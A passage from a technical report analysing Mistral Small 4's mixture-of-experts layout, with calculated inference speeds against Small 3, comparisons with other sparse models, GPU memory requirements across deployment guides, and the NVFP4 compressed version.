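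Either of the first two counts rounds to Mistral's "6B". The 6.5 billion figure is close to the third count, and Raschka lists 6.63 billion for the model. Adding the image encoder's 0.4 billion to 6.10 billion also gives 6.5 billion, although the encoder isn't used for text. The two readings differ by only 2%, so it hardly matters which one Mistral meant.

The 8 billion figure doesn't follow from the configuration. The two tables have 1.07 billion parameters, and adding them to the rest gives 6.6 billion, or 7.0 billion with the image encoder. Without the encoder, the tables would have to be almost twice as large for the total to reach even 7.5 billion, which would round up to 8. This is a guess, but someone may have added 1.07 billion for the tables to the 6.5 billion figure, which may already have included them, and got 7.6 billion. Anyone who used 8 billion to estimate decoding speed would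 overstate the parameters involved by about 30%.

About 2.5 billion of the 6.1 billion active parameters are the same for every token. These are the shared experts, the attention, the routers and the output table. The other 3.6 billion belong to the routed experts and change from token to token, so only the memory reads for routed experts grow as a server adds users to a batch. The output table takes up more memory than its parameter count suggests because, according to vLLM, Mistral's FP8 version keeps it at 16 bits.

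### How the layout compares with other models

Mistral's word "granular" has no fixed threshold, but Small 4 has few experts compared with other models of about the same size. The figures for the Poolside and NVIDIA models in the table come from Raschka.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Chosen | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | 6.1B | 128 | 4 | 1 |
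| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B | 5.1B | 128 | 4 | none |
| Poolside's 118B model | 118B | 8B | 256 | 10 | 1 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | 120B | 12B | 512 | 22 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B | 41B | 128 | 4 | 1 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, released in August 2025, is the most similar model by these numbers. It has the same number of layers, and its experts have 24.9 million parameters each, almost the same as Small 4's 25.2 million. The main difference in this part of the model is Small 4's shared expert. Over 36 layers, the shared experts add 0.9 billion active parameters per token, nearly all of the 1 billion by which Small 4's active count exceeds that of GPT-OSS. The attention is quite different, since GPT-OSS shares keys and values between heads, as Small 3 does, and half of its layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens.

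Mistral had used the same numbers of experts in a larger model three months before Small 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) reports 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, and the model directory ApX lists 128 experts, four active and one shared. Each expert has a hidden size of 7,168 and an inner size of 4,096, which makes it three and a half times as large as an expert in Small 4.

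The figures from ApX need one correction. If all 61 layers had 129 experts of that size, the experts alone would have 693 billion parameters, more than Mistral's total for the whole model. ApX also lists a size for ordinary feed-forward networks, so a few layers probably have one of those instead of experts. With three such layers, the experts would have 659 billion parameters, which leaves a reasonable number for the rest of the model.

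Large 3 looks a lot like DeepSeek's recent models, but with half as many experts, each twice as wide. The DeepSeek-type configuration on Hugging Face has the same 61 layers, 128 attention heads and latent vector of 512 numbers, but has 256 experts with an inner size of 2,048 and uses eight of them per token. The total width of the routed experts is the same in both models, as is the total width of the experts used for each token. If Mistral started from DeepSeek's design, it made the experts less granular.

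The newer Large 4 uses a slightly smaller share of its parameters for each token than Large 3, 4.7% compared with 6.1%. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives 49 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. Raschka counts 52 billion active, and the difference may again depend on which tables each count includes. Mistral also calls this model "granular", but its page doesn't give the number of experts. Large 4 keeps latent attention and adds a selection step, so that each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. Small 4 has no such step, so each token attends to all the earlier ones.

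### Many small experts or a few large ones

Smaller experts allow more combinations, and each can specialise more narrowly. Splitting each of 128 experts in half and choosing eight of the resulting 256 takes the same computation as choosing four of the original 128. If the router can choose any set of experts, the split raises the number of possible sets from 10.7 million to about 410 trillion. However, GPUs work best on large multiplications, and smaller experts break the same work into more and smaller pieces, with more routing to manage.

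Research from 2025 mostly supports having many experts and using few of them, but gives less support for making each one as small as possible. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes tests that varied the total number of experts while keeping the active parameters fixed. A model with 48 times as many experts as each token used needed 1.69 times less training computation to reach the same error than a model with 8 times as many, and 1.15 times less than one with 32 times as many, which is the ratio in Small 4. By that measure Small 4 already has most of the benefit, though its training data and sizes were different and the numbers may not carry over exactly.

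Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and examined expert size separately from other factors. They found that efficiency depended mainly on the share of experts in use and the amount of training computation. Expert size had a smaller effect, and efficiency was highest in a middle range of sizes.

These studies measure how good a model gets for a given amount of training, not how fast it answers. JetBrains' trial for Mellum 2 is more relevant to Mistral's speed claims. Cutting the active experts from eight to two reduced latency by a factor of only 1.5. But the trial varied the number of active experts, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same computation went through fewer, larger ones.

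In 2026, sparse models have moved towards having more experts and using more of them for each token. Most of the big ones in Raschka's collection have at least 256 experts per layer and use six or more for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 and uses 16. One exception is MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters but, like Small 4, uses four of 128 experts plus a shared one.

Mistral hasn't published its reasons for choosing 128 experts and using four of them. It may have compared several layouts and found this one best for Small 4, or it may have reused a layout it had already tuned to save work, even if a different number of experts would have been slightly better. The start-up log William posted in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang* gives some support to the second explanation. The server loads Small 4's helper model for speculative decoding under the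 name "MistralLarge3ForCausalLMEagle", so at least some of the software for Small 4 was written for Large 3.

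## What calculation predicts about speed

The sizes of Small 3 and Small 4 are enough to calculate how fast each could run on a given GPU. The speeds below are calculated rather than measured.

### The two limits on a decode step

If the GPU reads data and does arithmetic at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long a decode step takes:

step time = the longer of (bytes read / memory bandwidth) and (operations / compute rate)

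In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) builds a detailed model of serving costs on this rule. It assumes the GPU always runs at its peak rates, so real servers are slower. Erdil compared a simple version with the speeds of companies hosting two Llama 3 models, and the fastest companies came within about a factor of two of the calculated maximum.

An H100 reads at most 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory and performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or roughly 590 operations for each byte it reads. In FP8, each parameter occupies one byte and needs two operations per token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a dense model's speed until the chip uses each parameter it reads for about 295 requests at once.

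The limit is much higher for a mixture of experts, because each routed expert in Small 4 processes on average only one token in 32. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), a study of models that combine latent attention with experts, multiplies the limit for a dense model by the number of experts and divides it by the number chosen for each token. That gives about 9,450 requests for Small 4. Mistral's suggested launch command allows 128, so counting bytes is enough to predict decode speed.

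The counts below assume that both models store their layers in FP8, and their vocabulary tables and caches at 16 bits.

### One request at a time

To generate one token for a single user, the GPU reads 5.6 GB of layer parameters and a 1.1 GB output table for Small 4, 6.6 GB in total, compared with 23.6 GB for Small 3. With a short prompt the cache adds almost nothing, so Small 4 could be up to 3.55 times as fast. A 40% cut in completion time requires only 1.67 times the speed.

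Small 4 in FP8 doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100, so a comparison on equal hardware needs two, with each layer of either model split between them. At peak bandwidth, a token then takes 0.99 milliseconds with Small 4 and 3.52 with Small 3. Real servers also spend time on other work, most of which takes about as long for Small 4 as for Small 3. This adds proportionally more to Small 4's shorter time per token, so it reduces Small 4's relative lead.

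Communication between the GPUs also adds time. When two GPUs share a layer, each gets a partial result, and they have to exchange and add these results about twice per layer. Even an exchange that carries almost no data takes 8 microseconds between two GPUs in the same machine, according to a formula that Erdil took from NVIDIA's communication software. The figure is plausible, since Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, fitted a base delay of 5.9 microseconds to measurements on H100 machines. At 8 microseconds each, Small 4's 72 exchanges per token add 0.58 milliseconds, and Small 3's 80 add 0.64.

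Small matrices also reduce speed, because a GPU reaches its peak bandwidth only when it has enough work for all its processing units. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, measured this on an H100 with two sparse models in FP8. In Qwen3-30B, whose experts take up 4.5 MB each, the expert computations reached 45–49% of peak bandwidth. The attention computations reached only 22–25%, because they used just 16 of the chip's 132 processing units. In Mixtral 8x7B, whose experts take up 168 MB each, the expert computations reached 79% and the attention computations 62%.

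Small 3's feed-forward tables are about as large as Mixtral's experts, so Mixtral's percentages are a reasonable guide to Small 3's efficiency. The last row of the table applies Mixtral's percentages to Small 3 and Qwen3-30B's to Small 4. It uses 79% for the output tables of both models.

| Calculated time per token on two H100s | Small 3 | Small 4 | Small 4's speed relative to Small 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
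| Reading parameters at peak bandwidth | 3.52 ms | 0.99 ms | 3.55× |
| The same plus traffic between GPUs | 4.16 ms | 1.57 ms | 2.66× |
| The same at the measured efficiencies | 5.20 ms | 2.87 ms | 1.81× |

The last figure is close to Mistral's 1.67, but this may be a coincidence. Small 4's experts take up 25 MB each, or 12.6 MB per GPU after the split, so they would probably run more efficiently than Qwen3-30B's, which would raise the ratio. But the calculation leaves out work such as choosing each token from the output probabilities, and including that work would lower the ratio.

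*The Limits of Speculation* (2026) also reports measurements that point to a large fixed time per step. In another sparse model serving a single request, the step time rose from 8.98 to 13.35 milliseconds as the number of experts in use per layer rose from about 12 to 29. If the time grows linearly, almost 6 milliseconds of each step don't depend on the number of experts. That figure is rough because the measurements in between are not exactly on a line. Overhead like this would help explain why Mellum 2 was no faster than a dense model with three times as many active parameters when it served one user.

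Prefill can reduce Small 4's lead further when prompts are short. A 1,000-token prompt uses practically every expert, so the two GPUs must read all of Small 4's 119 GB, which takes 17.8 milliseconds. Small 3 has far fewer bytes to read, and arithmetic limits its speed, taking 11.2 milliseconds at the peak rate. Small 4 becomes faster at about 1,600 tokens. From about 6,300 tokens, arithmetic limits both models, and Small 4 needs only a quarter as much, excluding attention.

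A few milliseconds of prefill make little difference to a 400-token chat answer, which takes more than a second to write, but they matter for jobs with short answers, such as sorting messages into categories. Small 4 would be only about 1.4 times as fast with a 1,000-token prompt and a ten-token answer, based on the times in the last row of the table.

### How many experts a batch uses

The average number of experts that a batch uses is easy to derive if every expert is equally popular and tokens choose independently. The chance that one token does not use a particular expert is 1 − 4/128, or about 0.969. The chance that none of B tokens uses it is that number multiplied by itself B times. The expected number of different experts in use in each layer is therefore

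128 × (1 − (1 − 4/128)^B)

Erdil uses this formula too, but warns that it doesn't cover shared experts. In Small 4, the shared expert, attention, routers and output table total 3.0 GB per step at any batch size. Each additional expert in use adds 0.91 GB across the 36 layers.

| Requests in the batch | Different routed experts per layer | Small 4 parameters read | Small 3 parameters read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
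| 1 | 4 | 6.6 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 4 | 15 | 16.8 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 6 | 22 | 23.1 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 8 | 29 | 29.0 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 32 | 82 | 77.0 GB | 23.6 GB |
| 128 | 126 | 117.0 GB | 23.6 GB |

With about six requests, Small 4 and Small 3 read the same number of bytes of parameters per step. With 32 requests, Small 4 reads more than three times as many as Small 3, and with 128 about five times as many.

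Those ratios apply to one copy of each model on the same GPUs. An operator with four H100s could instead run four copies of Small 3, one on each GPU, and divide the requests among them. Each copy would read 23.6 GB per step, and the four together would read 94 GB. Small 4, spread over the same four GPUs, would read less than that for batches of up to about 49 requests, and at most 26% more for larger batches. Small 3's advantage is therefore much smaller when it runs as four copies.

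### What measurements say about the formula

Step time depends on the number of experts in use, as the formula assumes. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed the expert layers of Qwen3-30B on one H100 and found that the time rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of experts. Their figures can also be used to check the bandwidth model. At 16 bits, an expert in that model takes up 9.4 MB, which an H100 needs at least 2.8 microseconds to read. A layer took 175.7 microseconds for an average of 48.8 experts with the normal router, and 106.8 microseconds for 25.1 experts with a router that makes requests share experts. The difference is 2.9 microseconds per extra expert, within about 3% of the calculation.

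In the same figures, about 34 microseconds per layer don't depend on the number of experts. If each of Small 4's 36 layers had the same fixed time, every step would take another 1.2 milliseconds, longer than two H100s take to read its parameters for one request. Replacing the efficiency percentages with this fixed time reduces Small 4's lead for one request from 1.8 times to 1.5, assuming that Small 3 has no such fixed time. The break-even point, measured in time rather than bytes, would then come at three or four requests instead of six.

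The formula is less reliable for predicting how many experts a batch uses. Qwen3-30B picks 8 of 128 experts, so a batch of 16 should use 82 of them. Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of 48.8. Part of the gap is because 16 was the upper limit and the batch shrank as requests finished. The requests in each run also came from the same test, such as a set of maths problems, and similar texts tend to use the same experts.

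The popularity of some experts may not, by itself, reduce the number used by much. When Ranjan and colleagues accounted for each expert's measured popularity but kept the choices independent, four tokens used at most 8% fewer experts than under even routing, and typically 2–5% fewer. They found much more overlap between neighbouring tokens of one text, which shared 20–45% of their experts in models with many small experts. That overlap doesn't help ordinary batches much, because each request contributes only one token per step.

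If Small 4 used 40% fewer experts than the formula predicts, as Qwen3-30B did, the break-even in bytes would move from six requests to about eleven. A server with very mixed requests might use closer to the predicted number of experts, or even more. *XShare* (2026) reports that a different model's batches used 62% of all experts at 32 tokens and 95% at 64. The formula for Small 4 gives 64% and 87%.

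Uneven routing can also slow a server if each GPU holds different experts. A GPU with a popular expert gets more tokens than the rest, and the others have to wait for it. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) describes how DeepSeek deals with this. DeepSeek spreads 256 routed experts over 320 GPUs, uses the spare GPUs for extra copies of the busiest experts, and revises the arrangement about every ten minutes. Tensor parallelism, which Mistral's suggested command uses, avoids the problem because every GPU holds a slice of every expert.

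### Where a threefold gain could come from

Small 4's prefill takes less compute and its cache is smaller, and both advantages grow with load. They could make three times as many requests per second possible, even though Small 4 reads more bytes per step.

In prefill, the layers of Small 4 need 11 billion operations per token and those of Small 3 need 44 billion, a ratio of four. Attention adds more operations as the prompt gets longer, and the mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce these, so the ratio falls to about 2.7 for a prompt of 32,000 tokens.

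The smaller cache lets more requests run at once. Suppose an operator has four H100s and every request has a context of 8,000 tokens. Each GPU can use 72 of its 80 GB for parameters and cache, leaving the rest as working space. The operator can run four copies of Small 3 or one copy of Small 4 spread over all four GPUs.

A copy of Small 3 takes up 24.9 GB, which leaves 47.1 GB on each GPU for the cache. Each request needs 1.31 GB of cache, so 35 requests fit on each GPU and 140 on all four. Small 4's parameters take up 30.1 GB per GPU and leave 41.9 GB, but each request needs only 0.18 GB of cache. That leaves room for 227 requests in total if every GPU has to hold the whole cache, or 908 if each GPU holds the cache only for its own share of the requests.

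A GPU that reads its full 72 GB takes about 21 milliseconds per step, whatever the split between parameters and cache, so each arrangement's throughput is nearly proportional to the number of requests that fit in memory. For Small 4, a full read takes 21.4 milliseconds and produces one token for each of 227 requests, or 10,600 tokens per second.

| Calculated decode throughput on four H100s | Four copies of Small 3 | Small 4, cache copied to every GPU | Small 4, cache divided |
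| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000-token contexts, memory full | 6,750 tokens/s | 10,600 tokens/s (1.6×) | 42,500 tokens/s (6.3×) |
| 8,000-token contexts, 128 requests in total | 6,550 tokens/s | 8,100 tokens/s (1.2×) | 12,200 tokens/s (1.9×) |
| 1,000-token contexts, 128 requests in total | 14,900 tokens/s | 13,300 tokens/s (0.9×) | 14,300 tokens/s (1.0×) |

The second row uses the limit of 128 simultaneous requests in Mistral's launch command. At that limit, much of Small 4's memory stays empty, and most of its advantage disappears. The third row repeats the calculation for short chats. Both models' caches are small in this case, so most of the data read is parameters, and the four copies of Small 3 have a slight advantage.

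Filling the memory with short chats would also return the ratio for a copied cache to 1.6, but it would take more than 1,800 simultaneous requests. The GPUs would then spend much more time exchanging data, and the table leaves out that time.

### The part played by attention

The gain in the first row of the table comes from Small 4's attention design, not its experts. If Small 4 shared keys and values between heads as Small 3 does, each request would need 1.18 GB of cache. Even with that cache divided by heads across the four GPUs, only 142 requests would fit. Throughput would be 6,670 tokens per second, about the same as the four copies of Small 3.

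This agrees with an argument against sparse models by Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), two researchers at the chipmaker AMD. In *The qs Inequality*, they point out that experts take up memory that a server could otherwise use for cache, and that the server reuses each expert for few tokens. They multiply s by q, where s is the share of the experts that a token uses, and q is the size of a dense model of equal quality divided by the size of the sparse model's active part, counting only feed-forward parameters. If the product is below 1, the sparse model reads more feed-forward parameters per token than the dense model does at the same batch size.

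For Small 4, s is 1/32. If Small 3 is the dense model, its feed-forward networks are 5.6 times as large as the four routed experts that a token uses in Small 4, and multiplying this ratio by s gives 0.17. By this rule, Small 4 reads almost six times as many feed-forward bytes as Small 3, which matches the count for large batches. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that, with contexts of 128,000 tokens, a dense model equal in quality to DeepSeek-V3 would have 4.5 times its throughput.

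Their conclusion doesn't apply to Small 3 and Small 4, because they assume that the dense and sparse models have the same attention and cache, while Small 4's cache is about a seventh the size of Small 3's. Their value for q, 5, is also uncertain, because it is based mainly on comparisons from 2022 between models with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters. If a dense model had to be much larger than Small 3 to match Small 4's quality, the comparison would favour Small 4 more. Still, their argument is a good reason not to attribute the whole gain to sparsity, since a dense model could use latent attention too.

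*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* argues for combining latent attention with a mixture of experts, because latent attention leaves memory for large batches, which give each expert enough tokens to use the chip well. In its simulation of 32 B200s, a newer NVIDIA GPU, 7,360 requests of 8,192 tokens fit in memory with DeepSeek-R1, which uses latent attention. Only 3,328 fit with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts that shares keys and values between heads. The method used above for the four H100s gives about 7,100 requests for DeepSeek-R1, within 4% of the paper's figure. DeepSeek-R1 had up to twice the simulated throughput per GPU of Llama 4 Maverick, though it has 1.7 times as many parameters.

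The comparison supports the idea that a small cache can more than make up for a large number of parameters. It is weaker evidence about actual speeds, because most of the results come from a simulator. The team checked the simulator against a real machine with eight H100s and against published timings for traffic between machines.

### Copied or divided caches

Copying the cache to every GPU instead of dividing it makes a fourfold difference in the first row of the table, so the server's layout matters as much as the model. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU some of the attention heads. In Small 3, those heads use only some of the keys and values, so the GPUs can divide the cache. In Small 4, all heads use the same latent vectors, so every GPU has to store and read all of them. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* concludes that tensor parallelism brings little benefit for this kind of attention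 during decode.

To divide the cache, each GPU can run the whole attention part for its own requests, then send the requests' tokens to whichever GPUs hold the chosen experts. This adds traffic between GPUs and takes some extra memory for copies of the attention parameters, which is not included in the table. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that one such transfer takes 17.65 microseconds on fast links, with 128 requests per GPU. Two transfers per layer would add about 1.3 milliseconds to Small 4's step and reduce the calculated gain from 6.3 to about 5.9.

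Measured gains from changing the layout are smaller. *Moebius* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B on eight H200 GPUs with between 8 and 2,048 simultaneous requests. Tensor parallelism was 1.5 times as fast as dividing the requests and experts among the GPUs when batches were small, but the second layout was 1.5 times as fast when they were large. The faster layout changed between 128 and 256 requests.

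That model doesn't use latent attention, and tensor parallelism across eight GPUs stores only two copies of its cache. Small 4 could gain more from dividing its cache, because four GPUs would otherwise each store the same data. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a server set up for the sixfold gain would be slower with few users, which fits Mistral's use of separate setups for its two claims.

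### From tokens to requests per second

Mistral's claim is about whole requests, so the calculation has to include prefill. Suppose each request has a prompt of 7,500 tokens and an answer of 500, both models reach half the peak compute rate in prefill, and memory is full during decode. The table shows how much of the four GPUs' time each request takes up, not how long a user waits.

| Calculated use of four H100s per request | Four copies of Small 3 | Small 4, cache copied | Small 4, cache divided |
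| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | 89 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Decode | 74 ms | 47 ms | 12 ms |
| Total | 163 ms | 72 ms | 37 ms |
| Requests per second | 6.1 | 13.8 | 27.0 |
| Gain over Small 3 | – | 2.3× | 4.4× |

The threefold gain Mistral claims lies between the two results for Small 4, so it's possible with long prompts and enough users. Experts account for most of the saving in prefill, and attention for the saving in decode. Small 4 would probably fall somewhat short of these figures, because its small expert matrices make it harder to reach the same share of the peak compute rate as Small 3 does.

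By contrast, for short requests with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, both models take about 39 milliseconds of server time per request. This assumes 128 requests in progress and the cache copied to every GPU. The time Small 4 saves in prefill only just makes up for its slower decode.

Small 4's predicted speed advantage also depends on how much memory the GPUs have. Mistral's suggested command splits Small 4 over two GPUs. On two H100s, the parameters leave only 11.8 GB per GPU for a copied cache, which is enough for 63 requests of 8,000 tokens. Decode throughput would be about 3,340 tokens per second, nearly the same as the 3,380 for two copies of Small 3. Two H200s, each with 141 GB of memory and a read speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, would fit 361 requests with Small 4 split the same way, and 154 with two copies of Small 3. The same calculation then gives Small 4 2.3 times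 the decode throughput of the two copies.

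## What hardware the model needs

A server for Small 4 needs enough GPU memory to hold all 119 billion parameters, the cache and intermediate results. Mistral's hardware list is confusing about how much memory that takes, because Mistral seems to have named whole servers where it meant single GPUs.

### Mistral's hardware list

Mistral AI lists the minimum hardware for Mistral Small 4 as "4x NVIDIA HGX H100, 2x NVIDIA HGX H200, or 1x NVIDIA DGX B200". For best performance, it recommends four HGX H100, four HGX H200 or two DGX B200 systems.

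HGX is NVIDIA's name for a board that carries four or eight GPUs, and a DGX B200 is a complete server with eight. Taken literally, the minimum is therefore 16 or 32 H100s, 8 or 16 H200s, or 8 B200s. Thirty-two H100s have 2,560 GB of memory, about 21 times the memory the model's parameters take up. NVIDIA used 32 H100s in four machines to fine-tune Small 4, but fine-tuning needs far more memory than answering requests.

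When Mistral asks for two HGX H200s or four HGX H100s, it almost certainly means single GPUs. The launch command on its information page splits the model over two GPUs and sets the full context window of 262,144 tokens. NVIDIA tested the model on one, two and four GPUs, and its ready-made container for Small 4 doesn't support running across several machines. The rental firm Vast.ai, in *Mistral Small 4 Just Dropped*, also asks for two H200s or four H100s, but leaves out "HGX".

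### Adding up the memory

The model's 119.4 billion parameters would take up 119.4 GB if all of them were stored in FP8. According to vLLM, the image encoder and the output table stay at 16 bits. If the embedding table does too, the total is about 121 GB.

Vast.ai and another rental firm, Thunder Compute, give the model's size as 111 GB, which is 119 GB counted in the slightly larger binary gigabytes. The 242 GB that Marie (2026) lists for a 16-bit version in *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?* is very probably the size of two FP8 copies. vLLM describes the published parameters as FP8, and 242 is twice 121, while a 16-bit copy would take up 239 GB. Mistral has included two copies of a model in one download before. The 94.3 GB folder in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501* contains Small 3 once as a single 47.1 GB file and once in ten parts. The mistake matters to buyers, since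 a user in *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* concluded from the 242 GB figure that even two machines with 128 GB each couldn't hold the full model.

The NVFP4 version is 70.8 GB, or 66 in binary gigabytes. The table shows what each set of GPUs has left for everything else.

| GPUs | Total memory | Left after FP8 parameters | Left after NVFP4 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
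| One H100 | 80 GB | doesn't fit | 9 GB |
| Two H100s | 160 GB | 39 GB | 89 GB |
| Four H100s | 320 GB | 199 GB | 249 GB |
| One H200 | 141 GB | 20 GB | 70 GB |
| Two H200s | 282 GB | 161 GB | 211 GB |
| One B200 | 180 GB | 59 GB | 109 GB |

The B200 figure is an eighth of the 1,440 GB in a DGX B200. Thunder Compute gives 192 GB.

A server can't use all of the remaining memory, because Mistral's launch command limits vLLM to 80% of each GPU's memory, or 64 GB on an H100. The parameters take 60.5 GB of that, which leaves 3.5 GB, or about 8 GB if the card's 80 GB are binary gigabytes, as they usually are. A single request that fills the context window needs 6 GB of cache on each GPU, because tensor parallelism copies Small 4's cache instead of dividing it. Intermediate results also have to fit in the same space. Mistral's two-GPU command is therefore borderline at best on two H100s, but comfortable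 on two H200s.

That is probably why the minimum for H100s is four. Four H100s leave about 34 GB free per GPU under the same 80% limit, enough for five full-length requests. Three would also have enough memory, but the model's 32 attention heads don't divide evenly among three GPUs.

### Why the deployment guides disagree

Other guides get by with fewer GPUs than Mistral, or ask for more, depending on the chip.

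| Guide | Format | H100 | H200 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral AI, minimum | not given | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral AI, recommended | not given | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| SGLang | FP8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SGLang | NVFP4 | – | – | 1 |
| vLLM | FP8 | – | 2 | 2 |
| vLLM | NVFP4 | – | – | 1, or 2 for the full context |

SGLang's guide lists two H100s as enough, while Mistral asks for four. The guide covers how to get the model to start, and it suggests a lower context length, such as 32,768 tokens, for users who are short of memory. Mistral's list makes more sense as a requirement for serving several users with long texts. SGLang's guide calls for more than one H200, although a single H200 can hold the FP8 parameters with 20 GB to spare. Thunder Compute considers one enough to load them. If NVIDIA's single-GPU test used FP8, it must have run on an H200.

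vLLM's guide also accepts two MI300Xs, AMD chips with 192 GB each. (The header above its launch command describes the default as eight H200s, but the command uses two GPUs.) More surprisingly, it warns that two H200s can run out of memory at the full context. The suggested remedies are to cut the context to 131,072 or 65,536 tokens or to switch to NVFP4. By the sums above, two H200s should have room for about ten full-length requests.

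vLLM doesn't give a cause, but the advice fits a server with latent attention switched off. One full-length request then takes 155 GB of cache instead of 6. In this mode, two GPUs can divide the cache by heads, so each holds 77 GB. The table assumes that vLLM may use 90% of each GPU's memory and ignores intermediate results.

| Set-up | Free per GPU after parameters | Needed per GPU, latent attention off | vLLM's advice |
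| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8, two H200s, full context | 66 GB | 77 GB | may run out of memory |
| FP8, two H200s, 131,072 tokens | 66 GB | 39 GB | suggested remedy |
| NVFP4, two H200s, full context | 92 GB | 77 GB | suggested remedy |
| NVFP4, one B200, full context | 91 GB | 155 GB | reduce the context |
| NVFP4, two B200s, full context | 127 GB | 77 GB | fits |

All five rows match the guide. With latent attention on, each of these set-ups would need only 3 to 6 GB per GPU, and a B200 would not need a reduced context. This is still an inference. Long prompts also need temporary memory that the table leaves out, and vLLM's command omits Mistral's 80% limit, which would keep some memory in reserve.

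The smallest requirement is 65 GB of system memory, listed by LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. Spread over 119.4 billion parameters, that is about 4.4 bits each, with nothing left for the cache or the operating system, so it's best to treat the figure as the size of a compressed file. In *Mistral Small 4 for Local AI in 2026*, Chan puts a common 4-bit version at about 74 GB and suggests either three RTX 4090s or a Mac Studio with 96 GB. Three RTX 4090s have 72 GB in total, so the file would barely fit, if at all. The Mac is the safer choice because its processor and graphics share one pool of memory.

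### Small 3 fits on one GPU

Small 3 takes up 47.1 GB at 16 bits, so one H100 can run it uncompressed with 33 GB left. In FP8 it needs about 25 GB. With further compression, a model of this size runs on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 2509 GGUF*, which describes a reasoning model built on Small 3.2.

Moving to Small 4 therefore cuts the computation per token to about a quarter but requires five times the memory for parameters. At Mistral's stated minimum, that means four H100s instead of one.

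Small 4's smaller cache offsets some of the extra memory its parameters need. The cache for a full 32K window in Small 3 takes up 5.4 GB, almost as much as the cache for a full 256K window in Small 4. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, each request needs 1.1 GB less in Small 4. Its FP8 parameters take up 96 GB more than Small 3's parameters. If the server stores Small 4's cache only once, the two models need the same total memory at about 85 simultaneous requests, a level that a company with a handful of users won't reach.

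### What NVFP4 does

A 4-bit number has 16 possible codes. In NVFP4 they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. Parameters are mostly tiny fractions, so the format also needs scales. Red Hat (2026) describes an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 16 values, and a 32-bit scale shared by the whole table that brings the 8-bit scales into a usable range.

If the largest parameter in a group is 0.030, the group's scale is 0.030 / 6 = 0.005. Another parameter, −0.011, becomes −2.2 when divided by the scale. The nearest available value is −2, so the model uses −0.010. A third, 0.004, becomes 0.8, rounds to 1, and is used as 0.005. If the group also contained a parameter of 0.3, the scale would rise to 0.05 and the 0.004 would round to zero. Because the groups are small, a large parameter like this affects the rounding of only 15 others.

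With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, each parameter takes up an average of 4.5 bits. The exact size of Small 4's file also shows which parts Mistral compressed. Marie reports that the compression excludes the image encoder, the embedding table, the output table and most of the attention parameters.

| Part | Bits per parameter | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, including the shared ones | 4.5 | 65.7 GB |
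| Attention and routers | 16 | 2.1 GB |
| Embedding and output tables | 16 | 2.1 GB |
| Image encoder | 16 | about 0.8 GB |
| Total | | about 70.7 GB |

The listed size is 70.8 GB, so the breakdown must be close to right. Keeping the shared experts at 16 bits would add another 1.3 GB. SGLang's figure of about 60 GB is half a byte per parameter, without the scales or the 16-bit parts. The NVFP4 version is about 41% smaller than the FP8 version, not 71% smaller as Marie calculates from the 242 GB figure.

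According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4*, the company made this version with the vLLM team and Red Hat after training the model. This version also rounds the vectors that enter the compressed tables to 4 bits, so that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. The older H100 and H200 lack the circuits to do this. SGLang restricts the format to Blackwell, while recent versions of vLLM can emulate it on older chips. Emulation saves memory and reduces memory reads but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

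It is hard to tell how much quality Small 4 loses when compressed. Mistral warns of weaker results on long contexts but gives no figures. Red Hat's page for the NVFP4 version has no accuracy table, although the company publishes such tables for other models. A copy of Red Hat's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* shows that another mixture-of-experts model, after compression, scored between 96.6% and 100.4% of its original results on tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and following instructions. The largest drop was in coding, from 77.3 to 74.7. Small 4 may lose about as much on short tasks, but its losses on long documents are hard to predict from these results.

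Marie tested Small 4 in NVFP4 on B200s against two models of similar size in the same format, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Small 4 took up the least memory, by about 10 GB, and was the least accurate overall, though it did well in programming. It did better against Qwen on LiveCodeBench than Mistral's own chart suggests, which Marie suspects was due to either the compression or a lucky run. The test didn't include an FP8 run of Small 4, so it can't show which weaknesses come from the model and which from NVFP4.

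Nemotron was also the fastest of the three, despite having 12 billion active parameters, nearly twice as many as Small 4. However, Marie's launch commands turn on speculative decoding for Nemotron but not for Small 4, so the architecture may not be the reason.

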